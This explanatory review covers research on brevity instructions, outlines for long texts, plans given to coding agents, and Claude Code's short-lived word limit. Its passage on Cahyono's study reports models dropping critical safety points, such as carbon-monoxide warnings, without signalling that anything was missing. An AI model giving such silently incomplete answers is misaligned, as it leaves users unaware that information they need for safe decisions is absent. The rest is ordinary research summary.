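In *Beyond Truncation* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026), the instruction "Be concise" shortened the answers of three small open models by 36% to 50% and changed their content. Only 2% to 5% of the sentences in the ordinary answers restated something earlier, so there was little repetition to remove.

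The researchers also built software that hid a sentence if the text already shown seemed to imply it. The result scored well on automatic measures, but the researchers read 936 of the hidden passages and found that 59% of the cuts had damaged the answer. In a list of names, for example, the software removed "It is a unisex name" from later entries because an earlier entry contained the same sentence, even though the sentence stated a fact about a different name each time.

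*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on brevity, and it also tested newer models. Five models answered questions about 100 everyday decisions, such as where to put a generator when it rains. Each question had two or three critical points, like the danger of carbon monoxide near an attached garage. The only change was the line "Prefers short, simple answers" in the model's notes about the user. The table shows how many answers left out at least one critical point.

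| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |

Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers contained no sign that anything was missing. These counts are conservative because a point was treated as absent only when two model judges agreed. The omissions weren't always necessary, since Gemini included the warning about distance in a 23-word answer about the generator.

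Cahyono tested two remedies under heavier pressure, with notes that described the user as anxious and a request to keep the answer simple. The first was an instruction to include everything that could affect the decision and to say so if details were missing. It cut unannounced omissions to between 2% and 8% of answers, but 13% to 58% of answers still lacked a critical point. In the second, the model listed one to three points the user must know, then looked at the user's preferences and wrote the answer. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than the instruction did.

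## Experiments on outlines for long texts

The list of points in Cahyono's second remedy was a plan for a short answer. An outline is a similar plan for a text of several thousand words, and software often uses it to split the writing into separate requests. This procedure helped models write much longer texts, but there is less evidence that it makes the texts better. Models also tend to repeat an outline's mistakes in the text.

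### How the procedure works

1. The model reads the task and writes an outline with a main point for each part.
2. It gives each part a number of words.
3. Software asks the model for one part at a time. Each request contains the task, the outline, the text so far and the part to write next.
4. Software joins the parts.

An outline for a 3,000-word history of a canal might set aside 500 words for the digging, 1,000 for trade and so on. When the model reaches the section on trade, it has the finished section on the digging and an outline that lists the railways next.

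The idea of using outlines comes from research on how people write. In 1981, Flower and Hayes described writing as a process of planning, putting ideas into words and reviewing. By 2018, researchers were using plans to generate stories with neural networks. In *LongWriter* (2024), Bai, Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to general writing tasks with a method called AgentWrite. None of the eight models they tested wrote much more than 2,000 words, however many the prompt requested, but GPT-4o reached about 20,000 words with AgentWrite.

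On tasks that called for at least 4,000 words, AgentWrite raised GPT-4o's length score from 5.6 to 86.8 out of 100 and its quality score from 85.3 to 87.5. On tasks of 2,000 to 4,000 words, the quality score fell from 93.0 to 90.2. GPT-4o judged its own texts in all of these tests. When the model wrote the parts in parallel, without seeing the earlier text, its quality score on the longest tasks dropped to 80.9.

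Some newer systems give the model a shorter version of the earlier text. In *TVIR* (2026), a system for illustrated reports, the model receives the current part of the outline along with the titles, summaries and subheadings of the finished sections.

### Direct and section-by-section writing in LongEval

In *LongEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much models gain from writing one section at a time. They collected 166 human-written documents (research papers, Wikipedia articles and blog posts). Qwen2.5-72B summarised each section in four or five sentences, and these summaries formed the document's outline. Models then wrote each document from its outline, either in one reply or section by section. The comparison of the two methods covers only the 50 research papers, and all the models date from 2024.

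Qwen2.5-72B also judged the texts. The content score measures how well a text follows the outline, and a higher repetition score means less repetition. The length score is a simple ratio:

length score = words written / words requested, with a maximum of 1 (shown as 100)

| Model | Content: direct | Content: by section | Repetition: direct | Repetition: by section | Length: direct | Length: by section |
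|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 87 | 82 | 66 | 21 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82 | 84 | 81 | 67 | 13 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81 | 85 | 85 | 67 | 15 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84 | 88 | 40 | 72 | 58 | 98 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71 | 71 | 67 | 72 | 17 | 75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78 | 79 | 69 | 70 | 28 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86 | 86 | 50 | 60 | 55 | 97 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 75 | 78 | 73 | 60 | 17 | 75 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 75 | 81 | 75 | 62 | 18 | 75 |

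Nearly all of the improvement is in length. The average length score rose from 27 to 88, while the content score rose from 79 to 82 and the repetition score fell from 69 to 66. GPT-4o's overall score rose from 61 to 82, but if length were excluded, it would have fallen from 82 to about 77.

Five of the nine models repeated themselves less when they wrote the text in one reply than when they wrote it by section, although Wu and colleagues describe the one-reply texts as highly repetitive. The texts these five models wrote in one reply were also very short, which leaves less room for repetition. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, the two models that wrote more than half the requested length in one reply, had the worst repetition scores, and both improved when they wrote by section.

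To check the judge, the researchers replaced some sections of Qwen2.5-72B's papers with sections from other generated texts. The content score fell from 88 with no replacements to 69 with half the sections replaced and 52 with 90% replaced, so the judge detected sections that didn't match their outlines. The repetition score stayed between 70 and 79, which the researchers take as a sign of robustness. But a section from another text is unlikely to repeat the sections around it, so this test can't show whether the judge detects repetition. Inserting copies of earlier sections would have been a better check.

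### The outline or the number of calls?

The direct prompt in LongEval also contained the outline, so the comparison can't measure what the outline adds. The gain must come from writing the text in several calls, each with a shorter target. A model that tends to stop after 1,000 words can reach 5,000 if software calls it five times.

The tendency to stop early seems to come largely from training. Bai and colleagues trained versions of GLM-4-9B on replies of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, and the models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. They then added 6,000 long texts written with AgentWrite to the training data, and models trained on this mixture could write over 10,000 words in a single reply. Many models from 2026 write several thousand words in a single reply, so separate calls probably add less length than they did in 2024.

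An outline can also help within one reply. In LIFEBench, outlines greatly improved compliance with an 8,192-word target. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) compared two models trained with rewards for good long texts, only one of which wrote out its thinking first. That model scored lower at first but finished with higher writing and length scores. But the thinking could include more than an outline, and the scores came from the same reward models that guided the training.

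Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, tested four outline methods against simpler prompts on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a more recent model. The model read an existing text, outlined it and wrote a new text from the outline. The SuperWriter method's outlines scored highest, at 4.36 out of 5. Compared with texts from a single call with no outline, its texts scored higher on one rating scale (6.50 against 6.07 out of 10) and slightly lower on another (6.61 against 6.70). The other three outline methods scored lower than the single call on both scales.

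This is weak evidence against outlines because the texts came from only six samples, the model judged its own writing, and some of the methods lacked important components. Even so, a good outline did not reliably lead to a good text. A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would compare writing with and without an outline, in one call and in several, at the same total length.

### Plans for whole books

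A model may also stop following its outline as the text grows. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, measured this in a model that their company, Pageshift Entertainment, had trained to write novels. They had other models summarise about 6,000 public-domain books by scene, by chapter and as a whole. The new model learned to work in the opposite direction, turning a request into a short preview, then a plan for the book, then plans for the chapters, and finally the prose.

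The test used 360 prompts, of which 240 asked for original fiction and 120 for fan fiction. For each chapter, the researchers rated from 1 to 7 how well the text followed the plan for that chapter, and converted the rating to a percentage:

adherence = (rating − 1) / 6 × 100

Adherence averaged 73.1% in the first chapter. This corresponds to a rating of about 5.4, not to the share of planned events that took place. Adherence dropped to 65.4% in the second chapter and then drifted down to a low of 37.2%. The last chapter tested scored 50.8%, about the middle of the scale.

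Zierstek and colleagues attribute the initial drop to the order of the stages. The model plans the first chapter directly from the book plan and writes it before planning the others. This could explain why later chapter plans fit the book plan less well. It is less clear why the text also departs from its chapter plan, unless the later plans are vaguer or conflict with what the model has already written.

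They consider adherence to the plan too low for reliable book-length writing, and suggest that the longer decline occurs because the plan loses influence as the text grows. But in their analysis of attention weights, the model still gave considerable weight to the plans in later chapters, so attention to a plan evidently doesn't guarantee that the text will follow it.

The researchers also rated how much survived from one stage to the next.

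| Step | Original fiction | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Request to preview | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| Preview to book plan | 54.2% | 28.1% |
| Book plan to first chapter | 39.2% | 31.1% |

The last row is hard to interpret because a first chapter should contain only part of a book's plan. The middle row is more worrying because it suggests that the model lost much of what the user wanted before it wrote any prose, so a chapter could follow its plan perfectly and still leave out those elements.

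### Errors carried from the plan into the text

*Planning Beyond Text* (2026) warns, citing earlier work, that inconsistencies in an outline can cause more errors later in the story. The closest controlled evidence comes from summaries. In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025), Grenander, Varia and colleagues trained the small model Phi-3.5-mini to list a short story's main events and then summarise it. In another condition, they replaced the model's list with one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two of the researchers checked the summaries of five stories by hand.

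| Plan | Important events covered | Claims supported by the story | Plan points included |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 75.3% | – |
| The model's own | 43.2% | 74.1% | 91.7% |
| Claude's | 74.2% | 84.6% | 87.8% |

The model followed its own plans closely, but the plans contained invented events about as often as the summaries did, so planning did not make the summaries more faithful. When the model used Claude's plans instead, its summaries covered far more of the story and contained fewer unsupported claims.

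The size of this gain is misleading, because Claude had made its plans from summaries written by people, not from the stories, so the small model was in effect given the content of a good summary. Some of the small model's own plans were also so long that they left little room for the summary, which partly explains the low coverage. Even with Claude's plans, about 15% of the claims were unsupported, because the model often followed a plan point and then made up a detail.

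This experiment shows that better plans lead to better summaries, at least with a small model and five stories. It doesn't show how far a single mistake in a plan spreads. To find out, researchers could put one false date or event into an otherwise sound outline and count how many sections repeat it, build on it or correct it, which none of these studies did.

### Planning from the source text

A plan might improve faithfulness if the model takes it directly from the source. In *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had three models pick out 30 important sentences and base a summary on them. The models either did both steps in one call or wrote the summary in a second call, with the document and the selected sentences in the prompt.

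The researchers measured faithfulness with SummaC, which estimates whether the source supports each sentence of the summary, and FactScore, which is the percentage of atomic facts that the source supports. The table shows both scores, in that order, for US government reports.

| Model | No plan | Plan and summary in one call | Summary in a second call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 / 78.8 | 59.2 / 88.5 | 65.7 / 83.4 |
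| Qwen3-8B | 48.0 / 90.0 | 46.5 / 85.7 | 65.7 / 91.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.1 / 90.3 | 50.2 / 86.4 | 60.8 / 90.0 |

With a second call, SummaC rose by 12 to 18 points, but FactScore rose clearly only for Llama. SummaC may give higher scores partly for staying close to the source's wording. When simple software chose the sentences instead, SummaC also rose for all three models, while FactScore fell. On meeting transcripts, however, FactScore rose by 3 to 5 points and SummaC hardly changed.

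Du and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their method consistently improves factual consistency. Putting the plan and the summary in one call lowered FactScore on the government reports for both Qwen models. The two-call version looks promising, but its gain depends on the measure.

Training may make plans more useful. In *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* (2025), models trained to plan summaries for lay readers had higher factual consistency scores than a version of Mistral trained without plans. The plans were questions for the explanatory sentences to answer, whereas Grenander and colleagues' plans listed a story's events. The kind of plan and the kind of text may both affect the results, so neither study shows whether planning helps in general.

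### Padding and repetition

An outline with word counts can require more text than a section needs. AgentWrite's planning prompt sets a minimum of 200 words for every part, even if the point takes only two sentences. LongEval's length score would not reveal this padding, because a 2,000-word section with a 500-word target receives the full score.

Word counts in an outline don't necessarily control the length of a text. In Song's test, SuperWriter set a length for each paragraph, yet its single-chapter texts were the longest and most variable of all, averaging 6,596 characters with a standard deviation of 4,864. The texts written in a single call averaged 2,419 characters with a standard deviation of 795.

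None of these studies measured how much of a section was padding. If Zhao and colleagues' results for biographies carry over, an outline that assigns a long section to a topic with little material might also make the text less accurate.

Repetition between parts is better documented. Bai and colleagues noticed that AgentWrite sometimes restated earlier paragraphs or kept adding summaries, even though the model was given the text so far. A model that writes one part at a time may write each part as a small essay with its own conclusion. Passing on summaries of earlier sections, as TVIR does, might reduce repetition, but a summary can omit an example that the next section then repeats.

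### Variety between texts

An outline can also make several texts more alike, which matters when a user wants a choice of stories or ideas. Models already offer little variety. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) found that stories by ten models resembled each other more than human stories did. Making the models' word choices more random didn't make the stories much more varied.

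Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, separated the effect of having an outline from the effect of varying it. Their outlines were lists of four to six keywords for features such as tone, perspective and focus. They measured variety as entropy, which is higher when the next token is harder to predict, and split it into two parts:

total variety = variety from changing the outline + variety left when the outline stays the same

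For Qwen3-4B's answers to everyday requests, the total was 2.98 bits per token. Of this, 1.74 came from changing the outline and 1.24 remained when the outline was fixed. The figure for answers written without an outline was between 1.24 and 2.98. Compared with using no outline, using the same outline for every answer therefore made the answers more alike, and using a different outline for each made them more varied.

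A model judge also rated pairs of Qwen3-4B's answers as more different with varied outlines (5.6 on a scale from 1 to 10) than without outlines (2.1), and quality did not fall. These short outlines mostly set the style and angle of a text. A detailed outline would probably restrict variety more, but this experiment did not test one. An office may want the uniformity that comes from using the same template for every report. Someone looking for ten story ideas would do better to ask for ten different outlines first.

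### When departing from the outline helps

Low adherence is harmful when the text loses something the user asked for. If a plan for a detective novel has the gardener hide the key in chapter 3, and the model omits that scene, finding the key in chapter 20 makes no sense. Pageshift's results raise this concern, although the study did not test whether the chapters that departed furthest from their plans were worse. Its tests of writing quality covered only first chapters, where adherence was highest.

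Departing from an outline can also correct a flaw in it. *Nomad* (2026) describes a system that planned a report with a section for a chart. While writing that section, the system left the chart out because its research record did not contain enough data to plot. A strict adherence score would count this sensible omission as a failure.

Other systems change the outline as they work. In *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (2025), the model revised its outline as it read more papers. In a test on five topics, this scored 0.46 points higher for coverage and 0.33 higher for structure than merging outlines made separately from groups of papers. In *Beyond Outlining* (2025), the model alternates between planning and writing, so it can add detail to the plan where the task turns out to need it.

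If the model updates the outline whenever the text departs from it, later sections can take the change into account. The book model had no step for updating its outline, so a chapter could omit a planned event that later plans still depended on. Some departures correct a flaw in the outline and others are mistakes, but a measure of agreement with the outline counts both as errors. To tell them apart, a reader has to compare the text with the original request and the sources.

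## Experiments on plans given to coding agents

Coding agents are a good subject for testing whether following a plan helps, because their instructions often include one and a project's own tests can show whether a repair worked. In the largest such experiment, a standard plan helped even models that often ignored it, but a plan with a missing step could lead to worse results than no plan.

### The standard plan

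*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that gives a language model access to files and commands. The runs used four models, all released by the end of 2025: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model. These are no longer strong models. GPT-5 mini, for example, ranks 77th on an archived coding leaderboard from Vals AI.

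Most of the results come from 497 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems that people reported to software projects on the website GitHub. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases. For a calendar program that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, they might look like this:

1. **Navigate.** Find the file that calculates dates.
2. **Reproduce the bug.** Write a test for the number of days in February 1900 and check that it fails.
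3. **Patch.** Correct the code.
4. **Validate.** Run the test again, along with new ones for other years.

The plan is only text in the prompt, and no software enforces it. Liu and colleagues compared the standard plan with seven other settings. In each, they either removed the whole plan, removed reproduction, removed validation, added runs of the project's existing tests, added a written summary of the changes, moved patching before reproduction, or repeated the standard plan every five steps.

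### How the study scores adherence

Software sorted each action into a phase. A new test counts as reproduction if the agent writes or runs it before the first edit to the program's code, and as validation if it does so afterwards. Running the project's existing tests counts as a phase outside the standard plan. The researchers then calculated three scores:

- coverage = planned phases that appear in the run / phases in the plan
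- order = most phases that first appear in the planned order / phases in the plan
- fidelity = phases in the plan / all different phases in the plan or the run

The overall score is their geometric mean:

overall = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that only navigates and patches covers two of the four phases, so its coverage is 0.5. Its order score is also 0.5, because it does two of the four phases in the right order. It does nothing outside the plan, so its fidelity is 1. The table compares this run with two others.

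| Run | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate, patch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Reproduce, navigate, patch, validate | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| All four phases in order, plus existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

A skipped phase lowers two of the three scores, while an extra phase lowers only one. None of the scores measures how well the agent carried out a phase, so a new test that misses the bug still counts as reproduction. The software seems to sort actions into phases reliably, because two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand and their labels matched the software's almost perfectly.

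### What the models did with the plan

Devstral-small nearly always went through the four phases in order, but it also ran existing tests. GPT-5 mini ran existing tests too, and it usually skipped reproduction, especially on easier issues. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan, with a fidelity of 0.99, but it often left out phases or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest adherence overall. Uneven compliance is also common outside benchmarks. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports average compliance of 59.8% with instruction files in real repositories.

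Running existing tests can show that a patch has broken something else, so the extra tests are not really a fault. Liu and colleagues regard the lack of such tests in the standard plan as a gap. The next table shows how each change to the plan affected the number of issues resolved.

| Setting | Result compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| No plan | Fewer issues resolved by all four models, with small drops for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and larger ones for the DeepSeek models |
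| No reproduction | Clear drops for all four models, with a collapse for DeepSeek-R1 |
| No validation | A large drop for GPT-5 mini, a slight one for DeepSeek-V3, and a collapse for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Existing tests added | Almost no change for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3, and a very low rate for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproduction | Moderate drops for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, and almost no change for DeepSeek-V3 |
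| Reminder every five steps | More issues resolved by all four models |

The added summary hardly changed how most of the models worked, as one would expect of a step that comes after the repair.

### Why a plan can help without being followed

The DeepSeek models followed the standard plan least, but their performance fell the most when the researchers removed it. Without it, their runs were shorter and usually consisted of navigating and patching. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan had guided the models' reasoning even when they skipped some of its phases. A model whose plan includes "validate the patch" may look more carefully for the cause of a bug, or at least not stop at the first plausible edit.

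Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini lost little, probably because they work much the same way without instructions. With no plan, Devstral-small still went through the four phases in most runs. This result fits Anthropic's advice to delete instructions for verification steps that Claude Opus 5 already carries out.

### Plans with a missing phase

When the plan omitted only reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently than when they had no plan. This may be why an incomplete plan can do more harm than none. A model given a list of three phases can treat it as the complete procedure and skip a fourth that is part of the routine it uses without a plan.

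GPT-5 mini relied heavily on validation, which let it find and correct a faulty patch before submitting. DeepSeek-V3 tended to skip validation anyway, so it lost little when the plan omitted that phase. The harm from omitting a phase therefore depends on whether the model would have used it.

DeepSeek-R1's results are much weaker evidence about incomplete plans. When the plan left out the reproduction phase, the model wrote malformed tool calls on 349 issues, or 70% of the total. A tool call is text a model writes to make the software open a file or run a command. DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls as ordinary prose, the software rejected them, and the run ended after repeated errors. The same failure ended most of its runs when the plan left out validation, and it made the results with added tests impossible to interpret. The altered prompts seem to have disrupted the format of the model's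 tool calls, so these results are little evidence of whether reproducing a bug helps to fix it.

Fidelity scores can also mislead when plans differ in length. One extra phase gives a fidelity of 0.75 with a three-phase plan and 0.80 with a four-phase plan. GPT-5 mini scored about 0.76 with reproduction removed and about 0.84 when the full plan came with reminders. It was already running existing tests, so most of this difference may be due to plan length rather than to the model reproducing bugs against instructions.

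### Added and reordered phases

Asking models to run the existing tests at the start and end made little difference to the two that already ran them, but DeepSeek-V3 got worse. Liu and colleagues think the long test output at the start led it to work on the test environment instead of looking for the bug. The same step could be harmless at the end of a run, when the agent has already found the fault and can use the tests to check its repair for side effects.

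One plan told agents to patch the code before reproducing the issue, which tests whether they follow an order that makes little sense. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents replace this order with a better one. This is convincing for Devstral-small, whose coverage on resolved issues was 0.99. A test counts as reproduction only if it comes before the first edit, so Devstral-small must nearly always have written one before patching.

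The other models' scores are ambiguous. Under the study's labelling rules, any test after an edit counts as validation, so an agent that patches first and then writes a test to reproduce the bug gets no credit for reproduction. An agent that followed the reordered plan perfectly would therefore score 0.75 for both coverage and order, the same as if it had skipped a phase.

### Reminders

Repeating the plan every five steps is simple, and it was the only change that helped all four models. The gains remained when the researchers compared only issues with consistent results. Liu and colleagues argue that a plan loses influence as the prompt fills with file contents and error messages, and that a reminder brings the agent back from side tasks such as exploring unrelated folders.

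Two of their results fit this explanation poorly. Devstral-small's runs were by far the longest, averaging 179 transitions between actions compared with 27 for DeepSeek-V3. If plans mainly lose influence as runs get longer, Devstral-small should have strayed from the plan most, but it followed the phases and their order most closely. Reminders improved adherence only for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the other three models, although all four resolved more issues with reminders.

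The reminders may have helped in ways that the adherence scores do not measure, such as making each phase more thorough. Any interruption might also make an agent reconsider what it is doing. Inserting a neutral message, such as "continue with the task", every five steps would help distinguish these explanations.

### Does following the plan cause success?

Three of the four models followed the plan more closely on issues they resolved than on those they didn't, though the difference was statistically significant only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. The fourth, GPT-5 mini, followed the plan slightly more closely in failed runs. That difference could be chance, or it could arise because GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction step on easy issues and follow the plan on hard ones, where any agent fails more often. A pattern like this could make a helpful plan look harmful.

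| Issues | Runs that follow the plan | Runs that skip a phase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy issues | 18 of 20 resolved (90%) | 68 of 80 resolved (85%) |
| 100 hard issues | 32 of 80 resolved (40%) | 6 of 20 resolved (30%) |
| All 200 issues | 50 of 100 resolved (50%) | 74 of 100 resolved (74%) |

In this example, following the plan goes with more success at each level of difficulty and with less success overall.

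The positive correlations have a similar weakness, because failure can cause low adherence when a run breaks down before the later phases. DeepSeek-R1's failed runs with reminders covered 28% of the planned phases, just over one of the four, compared with 61% for its successful runs. Many of the failed runs probably ended before the agent could follow or ignore the rest of the plan.

Changing the plan gives better evidence because each model then works on the same issues under every setting. On that evidence, including the standard plan in the prompt helps. This doesn't mean that a failed run would have succeeded if the agent had followed the plan more strictly.

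### Issues resolved only without a plan

Each model also resolved some issues without a plan that it had failed to resolve with one. To see how much of this was chance, Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, then repeated the comparisons on the issues where all three runs had the same outcome.

| Number of issues | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
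| Same outcome in all three standard runs | 401 | 308 | 323 | 287 |
| Outcome varied between standard runs | 96 | 189 | 174 | 210 |
| Resolved only without a plan, at first | 34 | 28 | 23 | 11 |
| Resolved only without a plan, after the repeats | 4 | 16 | 4 | 7 |
| Resolved only without validation, after the repeats | 7 | 19 | 5 | 1 |

The second row is calculated from the first and the total of 497. With the same plan, the outcome changed from run to run on 19% to 42% of the issues. After the repeats, most of the issues that GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3 had seemed to resolve only without a plan no longer fit that description. The same check reduced the effect of reordering on DeepSeek-V3 to a fall from 38.3% to 38%, a difference of one or two issues.

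Liu and colleagues read the runs for the remaining issues and found a plausible cause. The standard plan had led the agent to write a reproduction test, but the test was wrong, and the agent spent the rest of the run trying to pass it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote the correct patch. The researchers find this worrying, because a model that fixes a bug without reproducing it may have seen the solution in its training data.

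The counts alone don't support this explanation, though. Liu and colleagues attribute the issues resolved only without validation to chance, since the agents had validated their patches anyway. For every model except DeepSeek-R1, there are at least as many of these as issues resolved only without a plan. Three failures also don't prove that an agent cannot resolve an issue. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt will fail three times in a row about half the time, and may then succeed with any plan or none.

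The number of issues resolved also differed significantly between some repeated runs with the same plan, which random variation alone should rarely produce. Something else may have changed between the runs, and it could also have affected the comparisons between plans, so the larger drops are more trustworthy than the small ones.

### Harder issues

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, whose makers chose projects less likely to be in training data. Adherence was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models often alternated between navigating and patching without reaching validation, and agents tended to check patches with existing tests instead of writing new ones. The issues are harder as well as less familiar, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the change.

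The models resolved few of the 266 Python issues, so the researchers kept only the 31 that at least one model had resolved with the standard plan. This selection is reasonable for comparing how closely the models followed each plan, but it is unfair to the other plans when comparing success rates. Regression to the mean would favour the standard plan here, whereas it favoured the new prompt in Hakim's brevity experiment.

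### Better plans and newer models

Unlike the standard plan, which is the same for every issue, a plan that another model writes can contain the cause of a particular bug. In *DCAS* (2026), Qwen3-Coder-30B worked on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with plans from different models. The issue counts below are calculated from the percentages and the benchmark's total of 500 issues.

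| Source of the plan | Success rate | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% | 214 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% | 246 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% to 56.0% | 271 to 280 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% | 289 |

The gain of up to 15 percentage points is large, probably because a strong planner can diagnose the fault and work out a fix as well as organise the work. The smaller model then only has to carry out the repair. Claude's plans helped Phi-3.5-mini with its summaries for a similar reason. *DCAS* suggests that Sonnet's plans beat those of the more capable Opus because they suited the small model better. But the difference is only 9 to 18 issues, which could be chance, given how much results varied between identical runs for Liu and colleagues.

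The plan can also come from the agent's own experience. In *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025), the agent tries to fix a bug, condenses the attempt into a short plan that includes what went wrong, and starts again with that plan. This raised the success rate for several models. The plan contains what the agent found in the code, which it could only have guessed before the first attempt. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

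A general instruction to plan seems to matter less for stronger models. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, compared a prompt that asked for a plan before coding with one that just asked for a solution. For GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the planning prompt raised some scores and lowered others. Nobody has yet repeated Liu and colleagues' changes to the plan on models this strong.

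Agents that plan for themselves tend to leave out the later steps. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) measured how many of the points in a validated plan an agent worked out before writing code. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to edit, 64.5% of those about how to make the change, and 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. The pattern was the same for OpenAI's Codex and for OpenCode, which covered only 24.8% of the last group. An agent can still validate a patch without having planned to. But GPT-5 mini did badly when its plan left validation out, so it makes sense for a person reviewing a plan before the agent starts to look at the checks first.

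Some developers also save agents' plans in files next to the code. According to *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), the most pressing open question is whether these files improve the work.

### Fixed plans and plans the agent can revise

A plan written at the start of a task is based on what the agent knows at that point. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) describes a setup for web agents in which one model writes a plan after seeing only the task and a screenshot of the first page. A second model then has up to 30 actions to carry it out.

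*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) tested web agents that explored a site and then planned again. The new plans were less like human plans. For plans in ordinary language, the share of steps that matched a human plan fell from 79.6% to 65.0%. For plans in PDDL, a formal planning language, the share of missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Yet the agents completed more of their subgoals and succeeded more often. Similarity to a human plan was evidently a poor measure of what would work on the site, although exploring may also have helped the agents in other ways.

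Another approach is to let the agent work without a plan and then criticise the result. *Review Beats Planning* (2026) argues that advice on how to solve a problem can mislead a strong coding model. In its method, the coding model writes the program, a reasoning model looks for errors, and the coding model corrects them. The reviewer can point to a faulty line, whereas a planner has to guess where the errors will be.

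Revision does harm if the agent abandons a good plan at the first difficulty. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) separates two failures that can look the same to an observer. An agent may choose a kind of plan that doesn't suit the task, or it may choose a suitable one and not carry it out. Reminding the agent of its plan could help with the second failure but would make the first worse. Liu and colleagues likewise advise against training agents for maximum adherence, and suggest using the scores to detect harmful departures from the plan during a run.

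*Learning When to Plan* (2025) tried to measure how often agents have a good reason to drop a plan. The agents played a survival game in which monsters or new resources could make a plan obsolete, and they learned to decide when to make a new one. After training with rewards, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16% before. A model judge classified another 41% as dropped for a good reason, up from 35%. By this measure, the agent had a good reason to drop about half of the plans it did not complete in time.

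## Evidence from products and workplaces

Products use length instructions and standing rules much more widely than any experiment does, but their makers often change several things at once. One of the few documented cases is a word limit that Anthropic added to its coding agent, Claude Code, in April 2026 and removed after four days. Anthropic also tested the effect of removing the limit, which is rare in evidence from products.

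### A word limit in Claude Code

Claude Code works under a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's own. While preparing Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot, Anthropic added an instruction to this prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in the final response "unless the task requires more detail". The exception applied only to the final response.

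According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and the line was released with Opus 4.7 on April 16. As part of an ongoing investigation into complaints that Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

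The complaints had begun in early March, so the word limits can't have caused most of them. Anthropic traced them to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | Models | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort setting | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less reasoning |
| Fault in clearing old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Repeated loss of earlier reasoning |
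| Word limits | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Less text between tool calls and in final responses |

The first two changes affected the model's reasoning, not the length of its messages. The second was meant to save money by clearing the old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every later turn. The model then continued the task without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed that it forgot things and repeated itself.

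Anthropic had fixed both problems before it added the word limits. But Opus 4.7 came out on the same day as the limits, so complaints from those four days could also have been about the new model. The evidence against the limits therefore comes from the evaluation.

### What removing one line can show

Using a method called ablation, Anthropic removed one line from the system prompt, left the rest unchanged and ran the evaluation again. If the score changes by more than it normally varies between runs, the line makes a difference in that prompt, though it might not in another. Anthropic itself blames the line "in combination with other prompt changes".

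The following invented scores show how such a combination can work.

| | Without the length line | With the length line |
|---|---|---|
| Without the other change | 80 | 80 |
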